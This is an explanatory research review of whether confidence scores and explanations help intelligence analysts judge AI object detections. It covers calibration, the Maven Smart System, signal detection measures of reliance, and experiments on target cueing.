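# Do Confidence Displays and Explanations Help Intelligence Analysts Who Use AI Detections?

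## What do these interfaces show an analyst?

Imagery analysts in armed forces and intelligence agencies study pictures and video from satellites, drones and surveillance cameras. They report the vehicles, ships, people and equipment they see, and anything that has changed since the last look. Sensors now collect far more than analysts can examine. In 2022 the chief technology officer of Maxar, a satellite company, estimated that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its images, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a guide from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. So agencies run software over the images first. The software produces detections, which are reports that an object of a given type is present at a given place. It is a decision aid, because an analyst then decides whether to accept or reject each detection.

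An interface can show a detection as only a labelled box on a picture. It can also show a confidence figure, which is the system's estimate of how likely the detection is to be right, or an explanation, which is information about why the system made it. Designers add both hoping that people will catch more of the software's mistakes. Whether these additions help people do that is a separate question from whether the detections themselves help.

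### From the sensor to the screen

In an interview with The Cipher Brief, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then head of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses imagery for the US government, compared finding objects in satellite images with checking faces at an airport passport gate. A traveller's face fills about 80% of the camera's view at the gate, while the object the NGA is looking for fills about 0.02% of a satellite's view, and somebody may be trying to hide it.

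The image first goes to a detector, a neural network trained on pictures in which people had marked the objects. The detector proposes boxes and gives each one a class, such as "truck", and a score between 0 and 1. It usually proposes too many, including several boxes on the same truck, so a further stage removes some. In STView, a video viewer from the company ImpleoTV, this stage drops boxes that score below a threshold, suppresses overlapping ones and applies any filters the user has set for particular classes. The remaining boxes appear on top of the video.

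*Object Detection on Imagery*, the manual for the commercial satellite company Planet's image viewer, describes an interface where each detection box comes with a confidence score and users can hide boxes below a chosen score. In a review mode, users go through the detections one at a time and press a single key to keep or reject each. They can also export all the detections without reviewing them. Planet's scores run from 0.3 to 1, which suggests that the company discards detections that score below 0.3 before customers see them. Other interfaces might also let an analyst correct a label or draw a box around something the detector missed.

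### What moving the threshold does

In a hypothetical satellite image, eight military trucks are parked at a depot. The detector draws ten boxes and labels them all "truck". Seven of the labels are right. The detector misses the eighth truck, which is under a camouflage net.

| Box | Score | What is really there |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.96 | Truck |
| B | 0.91 | Truck |
| C | 0.88 | Shipping container |
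| D | 0.83 | Truck |
| E | 0.71 | Truck |
| F | 0.62 | Truck |
| G | 0.54 | Shed roof |
| H | 0.45 | Truck, half in shadow |
| I | 0.38 | Fuel tank |
| J | 0.31 | Truck, partly under a tree |

What the analyst sees depends on where somebody has set the threshold:

| Threshold | Boxes shown | Trucks found | False alarms | Trucks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 10 | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 7 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
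| 0.7 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 6 |

Raising the threshold removes false alarms, but it also removes real trucks. The analyst has to set it above 0.88 to remove the container, and that also removes five real trucks. No setting detects the truck under the net. The best setting depends on the job. Someone watching for signs of an attack may accept a few sheds marked as trucks, while someone choosing targets for a strike has more reason to worry about the container.

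The errors also differ in how an analyst can find them. A false alarm is marked on the screen, where the analyst can examine and reject it. A missed truck is unmarked, so the analyst will find it only by searching the rest of the picture, which is the work the software was supposed to save. Automation bias means relying on a system too much, and so accepting its wrong answers or missing what it failed to flag. An analyst who approves the container may be showing this bias, and so may an analyst who carefully rejects all three false alarms but reports seven trucks without looking at the net.

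Counting trucks is only the first part of the job. Situational awareness means perceiving what is present, understanding what it means and anticipating what will happen next. At the depot, that might mean seeing eight trucks, recognizing that a supply unit is loading up, and expecting it to leave before dawn. Boxes relate directly to the count and only indirectly to the rest, so an analyst could judge individual boxes more accurately without understanding the depot any better.

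### When does 0.8 mean 80%?

It is tempting to read box D's 0.83 as an 83% chance of a truck. Nothing in the way a detector works guarantees this. Inside the network, the evidence for "truck" adds up to a raw number, z, which can be any size, positive or negative. A formula then squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1. A common one is

s = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

where s is the score. A z of 0 gives a score of 0.5, and a z of about 1.39 gives 0.8. The result has the form of a probability, but only a comparison with the truth can show whether it behaves like one.

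Calibration is the match between stated confidence and actual accuracy. Suppose engineers gather 1,000 boxes that a detector labeled as trucks with a score of about 0.8, then check what each one contains. If about 800 contain trucks, the detector is well calibrated at that level. If only 600 do, it is overconfident, and an analyst who takes the score literally will trust it too much. A fully calibrated detector is right about a share p of the boxes it scores at p, for every value of p.

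Engineers can often correct a mismatch afterwards, for example by temperature scaling, which divides every z by the same constant before applying the formula. A constant of about 3.4 would turn the 0.8 in this example into 0.6. The order of the boxes stays the same, however, so at the depot the container would still outrank five of the real trucks. Calibration makes the scores match how often the detector is right without making it better at telling trucks from containers. A detector that gave every box 0.7 and was right 70% of the time would be perfectly calibrated, but its scores wouldn't help an analyst decide which boxes to doubt.

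Well-calibrated confidence scores can also become poorly calibrated when conditions change. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes how soldiers in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps noticed an algorithm performing worse as the weather shifted, and worked with its developers to improve it. If accuracy falls in such a case but the scores do not, they will overstate how often the algorithm is right.

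Suppliers do not always distinguish between the two readings. Planet's support page describes the score as how likely a detection is to be a true positive, which would require calibration. Planet's *Technical Specification* for aircraft detections describes it as the model's confidence and includes a sample aircraft with a score of 0.805. Only a check against many images could establish whether about eight in ten detections with that score are real aircraft.

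A confidence figure applies to one box, while reliability information describes how often the system is right overall. For the depot, the reliability information might be "70% of boxes are correct", which is true of the ten boxes together and is the same for A and J. It also leaves out the truck under the net, because the truck never got a box. The NGA accredits AI models at this overall level. The trade publication MeriTalk reported in 2025 that the agency had drawn up criteria for judging whole models, along with a standard model card, a short document that describes a model. Such a card can help a commander decide whether to use a detector at all, but it doesn't help an analyst choose between box C and box D.

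### Ways of showing confidence

Even a detection shown without its score carries a little confidence information, since a box appears only if its score is above the threshold. Designers can show more by printing the score, drawing it as a bar, or grouping scores into a few levels marked by words or colours. In an interview published by Charles River Analytics, a US research company, one designer argues that people are inherently bad at understanding probabilities and recommends simple cues such as red, yellow and green.

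Replacing scores with colors hides differences between detections. Suppose green starts at 0.8 and yellow at 0.5. At the depot, boxes A to D all turn green, so the analyst can't see that the container scored lower than A and B. Box E, a truck at 0.71, and the shed at 0.54 are both yellow. Whoever picks the cut-offs makes part of the analyst's judgement in advance. Colors may still work better than scores if people misread the numbers badly enough.

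A less familiar option is to list every answer the system has not ruled out. *Artificial Intelligence and Justified Confidence* (2023), the National Academies' record of a US workshop, describes these lists, which statisticians call prediction sets. Box A might be labelled only "truck", and box G "truck or building". The length of the list shows how uncertain the system is, and its entries show which answers it is uncertain between. A technique called conformal prediction builds the sets from an existing model's output, aiming to include the right answer at a chosen rate, such as 95%. That rate is an average over many images, like reliability information, but the list changes from box to box.

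### What an explanation could add

A low score may lead an analyst to doubt a box, but it doesn't show why the box might be wrong. An explanation might help more with Box C, which has a high score.

One common type of explanation is the heat map, which colours the parts of the image that most affected the detector's answer. Planet's viewer also has a "heatmap", but it shows the detections themselves. If the colour around box C falls on tyre tracks beside the container, the analyst learns that the detector responded to the wrong thing. The analyst learns almost nothing from colour on the container itself, because a detector can respond to the right pixels and still mislabel the object.

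Some interfaces show reference images for comparison. These are labelled examples that the system treats as similar to the new case, perhaps three trucks from its training data. If all three have a visible cab and the object in box C has none, the analyst can see the mismatch. Other systems list the factors used in the detection, such as a length of twelve metres, a flat rectangular top and a position next to a road. An analyst who knows that this depot keeps its containers beside the road can discount the last factor, which leaves less evidence that the object is a truck.

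Each of these displays is useful only if it tells the analyst something the image doesn't already show, and reading it leaves less time for looking at the image. Analysts can also easily mistake supporting facts for the reasons behind a detection. Planet's viewer lists a box's diagonal length, the time of the image and the cloud cover, which help a person check a detection but don't explain its score. Explanations also cover only the objects the model detected, so there is no heat map for a truck it missed under a net.

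### The Maven Smart System

The main current example of such an interface is the Maven Smart System (MSS), which the data company Palantir builds for the US military. It grew out of Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that began in 2017 by using AI to analyse drone video. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of the journalist Katrina Manson's history of the project, recounts that special operators in Somalia found the first version useless and disconnected it. An algorithm later detected a person hiding in bushes whom every human screener had missed, but more than half of Maven's detections in that early period were wrong.

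Detections are only one part of MSS. CSIS describes a single map that combines satellite images, drone video, radar and other intelligence; the version at US Central Command drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Computer-vision models find and label possible targets, which appear in a yellow box on the user's screen, and analysts are responsible for validating the labels. In public demonstrations, a user can select a detected target, compare the forces available to strike it, order the strike and watch the result in the same interface. A wrong detection that passes review can therefore lead to a strike in a few steps. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that the military was acting on Maven detections by 2019, when one preceded a deadly strike on a vehicle near Barisha, Syria.

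CSIS calls the validation of labels quick and straightforward. One officer in Manson's book described rapidly agreeing with the algorithm: "Accept. Accept. Accept." That could mean the detections were good, or that nobody was really checking them.

The system has spread fast. In May 2024 Palantir won a contract to extend it to thousands of users at five combatant commands, the headquarters that run US operations by region or function (Albon, 2024, *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*). By March 2026 every combatant command used it (Bloomberg Government, 2026, *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven*). That month Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the Pentagon to make the system a program of record, which gives it a lasting place in the budget. The number of users rose from about 50,000 in January to over 100,000 in September,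 an increase that a senior official linked to the war with Iran (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*).

The individual services followed. About 5,500 Marines used MSS in the month before an August training summit (Terrill 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*), and on October 1 the Marine Corps opened accounts to authorised personnel at every level (Vincent 2026, *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*). The Coast Guard included the system in its plans in November (Harper 2026, *Coast Guard’s updated Force Design plan includes Maven Smart System*). MSS now also supports logistics, readiness and budgeting (Edwards 2026, *Cameron Stanley*), so an unknown number of its users do not review detections.

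Very little is public about what accompanies the yellow box. The CSIS guide mentions neither a confidence figure nor an explanation of individual detections. Palantir's *Overhead CV Detection*, a published data format for objects detected from above, has optional fields for the detection's outline, the object's class, the model that produced the detection and a "confidence label", such as HIGH. It is unclear whether MSS fills in that label, whether analysts see it, or what score would count as HIGH.

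There is just as little public information about explanations. Palantir's *Target Workbench* (2023), a guide to one of the applications that Army units use alongside MSS, describes how users can attach detections, photographs and documents to a target. These attachments give a reviewer supporting evidence, but they do not explain why the detector drew the box. According to CSIS, language models in MSS can also answer questions about detections. An analyst could easily mistake a fluent answer for an explanation, but it would be one only if the language model had access to what drove the detector's score. Public descriptions do not cover whether it has that access.

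Secrecy accounts for much of the gap. Probasco interviewed people who built and used MSS and watched an exercise, but withheld the system's details because the military was still using it in operations. Kraus notes that Project Maven has for years been exempt from reporters' freedom-of-information requests. To judge whether confidence figures or explanations would help MSS users, outsiders have to rely on experiments on other systems, often with volunteers instead of analysts.

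## How is analyst performance measured?

Experiments on these displays measure two abilities. One is finding targets, which means deciding whether an image contains an object such as a truck, and where it is. The other is judging advice, which means deciding whether the system is right about a particular case. Papers often score both with the same formulas and symbols, so readers have to check which ability a number measures.

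An analyst who rejects all three false alarms at the depot has judged every box correctly but has found only seven of the eight trucks.

The two scores can differ far more than that. A system might label whole images "truck" or "no truck", and report a truck in 90% of the images that contain one and 10% of those that don't. An analyst who accepts every label will find 90% of the trucks, which may be an excellent result, but will show no ability to tell right labels from wrong ones.

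### Sensitivity and response bias

Raw accuracy mixes how well people can tell two kinds of case apart with how readily they answer "yes". Signal detection theory, which took its modern form in the 1950s, separates the two. It assumes that each case gives a person an impression of how strong the evidence is, that these impressions vary at random, and that the person answers "yes" whenever the impression passes some cutoff. Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the average impression from "yes" cases and the average from "no" cases. Response bias, c, is the position of the cutoff relative to the midpoint between those averages. Both are in standard deviations:

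d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

H is the hit rate and F is the false alarm rate. The function z turns a share into a position on the normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. What counts as a hit depends on the task:

| Symbol | Finding targets | Judging advice |
|---|---|---|
| H | Share of images with a target in which the person reports one | Share of right advice that the person accepts |
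| F | Share of images without a target in which the person reports one | Share of wrong advice that the person accepts |
| d′ | How well the person tells targets from everything else | How well the person tells right advice from wrong |
| c below 0 | A leaning towards reporting a target | A leaning towards agreeing with the system |
| c above 0 | A leaning towards reporting nothing | A leaning towards disagreeing |

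A d′ of 0 means that the person answers "yes" equally often to both kinds of case.

Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, used the target-finding version. Their 290 volunteers decided whether a given theme was present among 16 words, so a lower c meant they were readier to say it was. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, used the advice version. Their 131 students accepted or rejected a system's choice of uncrewed vehicle for a mission, so a lower c meant they were readier to agree with the system. The same c, such as −0.3, would therefore describe quite different habits in the two papers.

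### Two displays compared

Suppose a system's advice is right in 75 of 100 cases, and researchers test two ways of displaying it:

| | Display A | Display B |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 60 of 75 | 69 of 75 |
| Wrong advice rejected | 15 of 25 | 10 of 25 |
| H | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| F | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Accuracy | 75% | 79% |
| d′ | 1.10 | 1.15 |
| c | −0.29 | −0.83 |

For display A, z(0.80) is 0.84 and z(0.40) is −0.25. Subtracting the second from the first gives a d′ of about 1.10. Averaging the two and reversing the sign gives a c of about −0.29.

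Most of display B's four-percentage-point gain in accuracy comes from people's stronger tendency to agree with the AI, which a paper that reported only accuracy would not show. Sensitivity (d′) barely changes between display A and display B, while c falls a lot. If people kept their sensitivity from display A but leaned towards agreement as strongly as they do with display B, their accuracy would be about 78.4%, so the stronger leaning accounts for roughly 3.4 of the four points. People using display B also accept 15 wrong answers instead of 10, which is a poor result for a display meant to help them catch mistakes.

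The gain also depends on how good the advice is. If p is the share of advice that is right, then

accuracy = pH + (1 − p)(1 − F)

If only half the advice were right and people behaved as before, they would score 70% with display A and 66% with display B. The scores would be equal if 62.5% of the advice were right, and below that people would do worse with display B.

It would be wrong to treat a negative c as a fault in itself. For someone who wants only to maximise accuracy, the best setting is

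c = ln((1 − p)/p) / d′

where ln is the natural logarithm. With 75% of the advice right and a d′ of 1.10, this gives about −1.0, so people using display B are leaning about as far as they should. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, reach the same conclusion from a similar model: accepting more advice helps when the AI is more accurate than the person, and can hurt when the person is more accurate.

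Accuracy also counts every error equally. An analyst choosing targets for a strike may deliberately reject many correct detections because accepting a wrong one would be much worse. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) similarly argues that people who seem to follow a system too rarely may have misjudged how often it is right, or may weigh the outcomes differently from the researchers. A score for agreement can't distinguish between these two explanations.

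### Measures of appropriate reliance

Even d′ for judging advice can mislead, because someone who ignores the advice can still score above zero. If a person answers yes-or-no questions correctly 71% of the time without looking at the advice, and their mistakes are unrelated to the system's, they will match 71% of the system's right answers and 29% of its wrong ones. That gives a d′ of about 1.1, the same as display A.

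To get around this, many researchers ask people for an answer before showing the advice, then let them change it. Only the disagreements count. As *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes, reliance cannot be inferred when the person's first answer already matches the advice. Two measures follow:

- **Relative AI reliance** is the share of cases in which the person switches to the right answer, out of those where the first answer was wrong and the advice was right.
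- **Relative self-reliance** is the share of cases in which the person keeps the right answer, out of those where the first answer was right and the advice was wrong.

Berger and colleagues reanalysed ten datasets, with more than 41,000 judgements on tasks such as diagnosing skin lesions and spotting fake videos. When the AI disagreed with them, people adopted its answer in only 34% of the cases where it was right and kept their own in 80% of the cases where it was wrong. Putting 0.34 and 0.20 into the formulas gives a d′ of about 0.43, which means people told good advice from bad only weakly, and a c of about +0.63, which means they leaned firmly against changing their minds. Including the cases where they agreed with the AI from the start would have made them look much readier to accept advice.

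*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance. Thirteen reported over-reliance (accepting wrong advice), and eight reported under-reliance (rejecting right advice). Ten used relative AI reliance, and nine used relative self-reliance. Some also counted how often people agreed with the AI or switched to its answer. Those counts are easy to collect, but they leave out whether the AI was right, so a rise in agreement could mean that people accepted more right advice or more wrong advice.

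Twenty of the 22 experiments asked participants for an answer before showing them advice. An imagery analyst usually sees the image and the AI's detection box together. Committing to an answer first may make people more stubborn, or more careful, than they would be at work. Twenty of the 22 experiments also tested novices.

### Which comparisons does a study need?

To find out what a confidence figure or explanation adds, researchers need to know how well four arrangements perform: the person alone, the system alone, the person with advice alone, and the person with advice plus the display. Suppose the results are:

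| Arrangement | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Person alone | 70% |
| System alone | 80% |
| Person with advice alone | 78% |
| Person with advice and a confidence figure | 79% |

The advice alone produced eight of the nine points between 70% and 79%, but without the third row, the whole gain would seem to come from the confidence figure. Accepting every answer would have scored 80%, but without the second row, 79% would look like successful teamwork. Without the first row, readers can't tell whether the advice helped at all. If advice alone had lowered accuracy from 82% to 78%, a display that raised it to 79% would have restored only part of the lost accuracy. Published experiments don't always include all four conditions, and Zelnio and Fendley's experiment on identifying targets in images lacks one.

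*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes an experiment that shows why it matters to measure the AI's accuracy on its own. In detecting fake hotel reviews, people were 55% accurate alone and 69% accurate with AI, but the AI alone was 73% accurate. In classifying pictures of birds, people were 81% accurate alone and 90% accurate with an AI that was also 73% accurate alone, so the combination did better than either. Comparing only aided and unaided people would have shown an improvement on both tasks, but not that the AI did better alone on the hotel reviews.

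The same pattern appears across the 106 experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled, all of which reported results for people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination beat people alone by 0.64 standard deviations but fell 0.23 standard deviations short of the better of the two alone. Which baseline matters more depends on the job. If law or policy requires a person to decide, it may be enough for the combination to beat the unaided person.

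Vaccaro and colleagues' analysis did not require experiments to include a condition with AI advice alone. It tested whether showing confidence or explanations was associated with better results and found no significant difference. But this comparison pooled experiments with different tasks, people and AI systems, so it is weaker evidence than an experiment that compares the same advice with and without a confidence display or explanation.

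For detection software, the system-alone score also depends on the threshold, so a fair comparison uses the setting that people in the experiment saw.

The order of the comparisons also matters. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), an experiment on planning meals for people with diabetes, 108 participants answered each of 20 questions three times, first unaided, then with the AI's advice, and then with one of six forms of extra support, such as an explanation. This design separates the effect of the advice from that of the extra support, but participants have also had the most time to think by their last answer. A group that answered a third time without extra support would show how much of the change came from reconsidering the question. Benk and Miller avoided this problem by randomly assigning people to receive either advice alone or advice with an explanation.

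### Rare targets and rare errors

Many experiments put a target in half the images or more, whereas an analyst monitoring a wide area may go through hundreds of images without finding one. Suppose an analyst reports a target in 90% of the images that contain one and in 10% of the images that don't, a d′ of about 2.56. The table shows what happens over 1,000 images:

| | 500 images with targets | 10 images with targets |
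|---|---|---|
| Targets found | 450 | 9 |
| False reports | 50 | 99 |
| Share of reports that are right | 90% | 8% |
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |

The analyst's skill and accuracy are the same in both columns, but almost every report is false when targets are rare. A commander who judged those reports by an experiment with targets in half the images would trust them far too much.

Accuracy also becomes a bad goal. With only ten targets, an analyst who reports nothing is 99% accurate. The earlier formula for the best cutoff gives a c of about +1.8 here. An analyst who used that cutoff would make about one false report and be 99.2% accurate, but would find only three of the ten targets. People tend to become more reluctant to report a target when targets are rare, so hit rates from a target-rich experiment may not hold in real work.

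*Automatic Target Cueing and Operator Performance*, a 1997 US Air Force study by See, Davis and Kuperman, is an extreme example of the problem. Twelve volunteers looked for a mobile missile launcher in radar images, with and without four boxes marking possible targets. Every image contained the launcher, so the volunteers only had to decide where it was, and the study can't show how often the boxes would lead someone to report a launcher where there was none. The researchers also couldn't calculate an ordinary false alarm rate, so they estimated d′ by assuming that the volunteers were choosing among the three vehicles present.

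An overall score can also hide which cases people miss. In *Human Autonomy Teaming and AI Metacognition in Maritime Threat Assessment* (Schulze, Gallant and colleagues, 2026), 35 people, most of them students, sorted simulated vessels into friendly, uncertain and suspect without AI. Their overall accuracy was between 77% and 85%, depending on the scenario, but they recognised over 95% of the friendly vessels and only 60% to 75% of the suspect ones, which mattered most.

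When people judge advice, the rare event is an error by the system. Tatasciore and colleagues made their system wrong in 25% of cases, partly to get enough errors to analyse. Even 25 errors give only a rough estimate of one person's behaviour, since a 60% rejection rate would have a standard error of about ten percentage points. Also, z has no finite value at 0 or 1, so Tatasciore and colleagues used a common correction that replaces 0 with 0.5/n and 1 with (n − 0.5)/n, where n is the number of cases. If a very reliable system made just one error in a session, n would be 1 and both values would become 0.5. A person who caught the error and a person who missed it would then get the same F.

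Researchers therefore tend to test systems that are wrong more often than a good operational system would be. This makes the errors measurable, but people who encounter an error every few minutes may stay more alert than people who encounter one a month.

### Trust, self-confidence, speed and workload

Researchers often ask people how much they trusted the system, how sure they were and how hard they had to work. These answers are useful, but they don't show whether people made better decisions.

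In the Air Force study, the boxes made volunteers more confident but not more accurate overall. Volunteers found the launcher in 79% of images both with and without the boxes. Their sensitivity (d′) was 1.8 and they took about five and a half seconds in both conditions, but their average confidence rose from 4.1 to 4.4 on a six-point scale when they had the boxes. The boxes did affect accuracy on particular images. Volunteers found the launcher 88% of the time when boxes marked all three vehicles, and 71% of the time when all four boxes were false alarms.

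Self-reports can also stay about the same when performance changes. In the maritime simulation, accuracy differed significantly between scenarios, but self-confidence, workload and measured situational awareness did not.

Trust is closer to response bias than to sensitivity. *Effects of trust and perceived self efficacy on aided judgement*, a study of people using software aids, found that those who already trusted similar systems differed from others in how readily they accepted the aid's advice. Being readier to accept advice could make someone more accurate with a good system and less accurate with a bad one. Raees and Papangelis note that people may also trust a system because it agrees with them, or rely on one they distrust because they have to.

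Speed is an ambiguous measure because the quickest way to deal with advice is to accept it without checking. In Benk and Miller's study, the fastest group received a plain recommendation and took about 29 seconds per puzzle, while the slowest explored the evidence without a recommendation and took about 49. The two groups did not differ significantly in accuracy or d′. But the recommendation lowered c by 0.19 compared with having no AI, so people needed less evidence before reporting a theme. A study that measured only time and overall accuracy would have missed this change.

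Lower workload is ambiguous in the same way. In the vehicle task, a more detailed display lowered perceived workload and raised trust, but people did not reject more of the system's wrong advice. A display that saves effort at equal accuracy would still be valuable to an analyst with thousands of images to review, but researchers have to measure accuracy to establish that it was equal.

### Measuring situational awareness

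Accuracy and situational awareness are poor substitutes for each other. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies, found only a moderate association between awareness and task performance. A study therefore has to measure both to support claims about both. Tatasciore and colleagues, for example, did not measure awareness.

The Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT) tests what people know during a task. Researchers pause a simulation at moments participants can't predict, hide the screens and ask questions with known answers. At the depot, they might ask how many trucks are present, what the unit is doing and where it will probably go next. These questions test perception, understanding and anticipation, and researchers can score each separately.

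*Measuring Situation Awareness* (2026), a review of 14 earlier reviews, found more evidence for the validity of SAGAT than for other techniques, but also concerns about its practicality. The pauses interrupt the work, and Festa, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Physiological measurement of situation awareness*, note that this limits SAGAT's use outside simulations. They collected brain recordings as a possible way to track awareness without interrupting the work. Hiding the screen also makes SAGAT partly a memory test, so an analyst who doesn't remember the number of trucks but knows exactly where to look it up will score badly.

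The Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM) leaves the task running and the screen visible. The person gets a signal that a question is waiting and accepts it when ready. Researchers record whether the answer is right and how long it took. A fast correct answer suggests that the person already knew it or knew where to find it. SPAM suits an analyst's work better than a memory test does. But the questions add to the workload, and an analyst who is asked about the northern road may look there because of the question. Slow answers are also hard to interpret, since the person may have been unaware of the situation or just busy.

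Both techniques depend on asking the right questions. If researchers ask only about objects the software has already marked, a display full of boxes will seem to produce excellent awareness, even if no analyst has noticed an unmarked truck under a net.

The Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART) avoids questions about the scene and asks people to rate their own experience, usually after the task. Researchers combine the ratings into three totals and calculate

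SART = U − (D − S)

where U is understanding, D is the demand the situation placed on the person's attention, and S is the attention the person had available. It is quick, cheap and usable in real operations, where nobody can pause events or may even know the right answers.

SART's main weakness is that people can't report what they don't know they missed. An analyst who has overlooked the eighth truck may feel fully informed. The formula also allows the score to rise when people's ratings of their own understanding stay the same. If U is 5, D is 6 and S is 4, the score is 3. A tidier display that lowers D to 4 raises the score to 5. A higher SART score may therefore mean only that the work felt easier.

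## Do confidence figures make people more accurate at identifying targets in images?

Good advice can make people much more accurate at identifying targets in images. Adding a confidence figure to the advice seems to have a much smaller effect, and in some experiments it lowered accuracy. There is little evidence about the figure's separate effect, because most researchers have shown one either to everyone who received advice or to no one.

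Zelnio and Fendley showed a confidence figure to all 30 participants. The participants classified military vehicles in optical, infrared and radar images, either unaided or with one of four decision aids. They were 63.7% accurate unaided, 80.7% with an aid that offered one suggestion plus reference images, and 86.5% with an aid that offered two suggestions.

These gains are large, but all four aids displayed a percentage along with their advice, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the percentage from that of the advice.

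Showing a system's second suggestion could help even without a confidence figure. Suppose the system's top answer is right for 75% of images, and its second answer is right for another 20%. Someone who always takes the top answer will score 75%. Someone who compares the two suggested vehicles, and picks the right one nine times out of ten when it is there, will score 85.5%.

Trust ratings were a poor guide to choosing the best aid. People were less accurate with the aid they trusted most than with the two-suggestion aid.

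### Cueing experiments in the 1980s and 1990s

Decades before Project Maven, researchers were testing people who used target-marking software. Most of these experiments varied how often the marks were right, and they show how much people's accuracy depends on this even without confidence figures.

See and colleagues reviewed this work in their Air Force report. In a 1986 experiment with radar images, Jauer and colleagues found that people correctly designated 67% of targets without software. They did no better with software that produced three false alarms per image, but reached 90% when it produced one per image and 93% when it produced none. In 1980, Fulkerson found that people did better with software than without it when it marked the real target and only one false one. Participants said that more than four false alarms distracted them, but that having very few made them uneasy.

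Results were more favourable to imperfect software in US Navy experiments on infrared images of ships. Weisgerber and Savage asked people to identify ships from seven classes, using a system whose suggestions were right 50%, 70% or 90% of the time. The suggestions improved accuracy at all three levels. Even the 50% system was well above chance, since guessing among seven classes would be right only about 14% of the time. When Kibbe and Weisgerber limited people to between two and eight seconds per ship, only the 70% and 90% systems improved accuracy significantly. The 90% system saved people about a third of a second.

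See and colleagues' own experiment, in which volunteers looked for a mobile missile launcher, found no overall gain from four boxes marking possible targets. The average hid large differences between images. The launcher stood near two other military vehicles on open ground, beside a line of trees, or among scattered bushes and pines. This table gives the share of images in which volunteers found it:

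| Where the boxes were | Open ground | Beside trees | Scattered trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| No boxes | 95% | 80% | 63% |
| Four on background | 100% | 61% | 51% |
| Launcher, one other vehicle, two on background | 95% | 91% | 53% |
| All three vehicles, one on background | 86% | 96% | 82% |

On open ground, volunteers had no trouble ignoring four wrong boxes. Among scattered trees, they performed much worse when every box was wrong, taking an average of 14.5 seconds to find the launcher, compared with 8.6 seconds when there were no boxes. Their confidence in their own answers also fell, from 3.1 to 2.5 on the six-point scale. They seem to have noticed that something was wrong but been unable to recover.

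The wrong boxes may not be the only cause of the lower accuracy. The "no boxes" row averages all the images, while each of the other rows covers a third of them. The images in which the software missed all three vehicles may have been harder for people too.

The software measured how strongly each marked spot stood out from its surroundings. See and colleagues used these readings to choose the four boxes for each image, but did not show the readings to the volunteers. If the readings were weaker in images where every box was wrong, displaying them could have warned the volunteers. The experiment did not test this.

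Entin, Entin and Serfaty came closer to testing a figure in 1996, according to See and colleagues' review. People looked for targets among seven to ten black silhouettes in a distorted scene. The software drew squares around possible targets, and people could request more information about each one. It came in three versions:

- **Alpha** showed the known target that most resembled the object.
- **Beta** showed the same match with a confidence rating.
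- **Delta** showed the three closest matches in order.

Alpha and Beta differ only in the confidence rating, a comparison that Zelnio and Fendley's experiment lacks. The clearest result, however, concerned Delta. People did best with Delta when the software marked 90% of targets and 10% of other objects, but worst with it when the software marked 90% of targets and 40% of other objects. Perhaps three plausible matches helped people identify real targets but also made it easier to mistake other objects for targets.

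Zelnio and Fendley's two-suggestion aid might therefore lose its advantage with a less accurate system. The 1996 participants' preferences were also a poor guide to their performance. Most said they would choose Beta under heavy time pressure, although they had done better with Delta when the software was accurate.

In a follow-up the next year, Entin and Entin used only Beta. People were again more accurate with the software than without it, but took about 25% longer to decide. See and colleagues suggest that requesting the extra information may account for the extra time. An analyst with thousands of images to review might not accept that delay.

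### Do analysts use the figures they see?

*An informative confidence metric for ATR* (2003), from Sandia National Laboratories, a US government laboratory, argues that image analysts need a confidence metric to get the most out of automatic target recognition (ATR). The Sandia researchers thought the field had neglected the subject. Their argument is reasonable, but experiments are needed to show whether analysts do better with such a metric.

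One of the few experiments with working analysts comes from the University of Haifa and the Israeli Air Force. In *The Effects of the Reliability of an Automatic Target Recognition System*, Setter, Marciano and colleagues (2007) asked 12 expert radar analysts to mark the targets in images that each contained 10 to 18 objects. In some blocks of images, red rectangles showed what a simulated recognition system had picked out. The researchers told analysts beforehand whether 80%, 50% or 33% of the rectangles were on real targets. Analysts also worked through mirror images of the same scenes without rectangles.

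| Stated reliability | Targets marked: unaided | Targets marked: aided | Other objects marked: unaided | Other objects marked: aided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 58% | 71% | 18% | 27% |
| 50% | 69% | 69% | 24% | 23% |
| 33% | 66% | 52% | 26% | 21% |

With the 80% system, analysts found 13 percentage points more of the targets but also wrongly marked 10 points more of the other objects. With the 33% system, they marked fewer targets and fewer other objects, and found barely half the targets. The change in sensitivity (d′) did not differ significantly between the three reliability levels. Setter and colleagues concluded that reliability had changed how readily analysts marked an object, not how well they recognised targets.

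That conclusion is less certain for the 33% system. The analysts' average d′ was 0.25 higher with the rectangles than without them, but calculating d′ from the average rates in the table gives a fall of about 0.2. Both calculations are legitimate, because the average of individual scores can differ from a score calculated from average rates. With only 12 people, it is hard to tell which better describes the effect.

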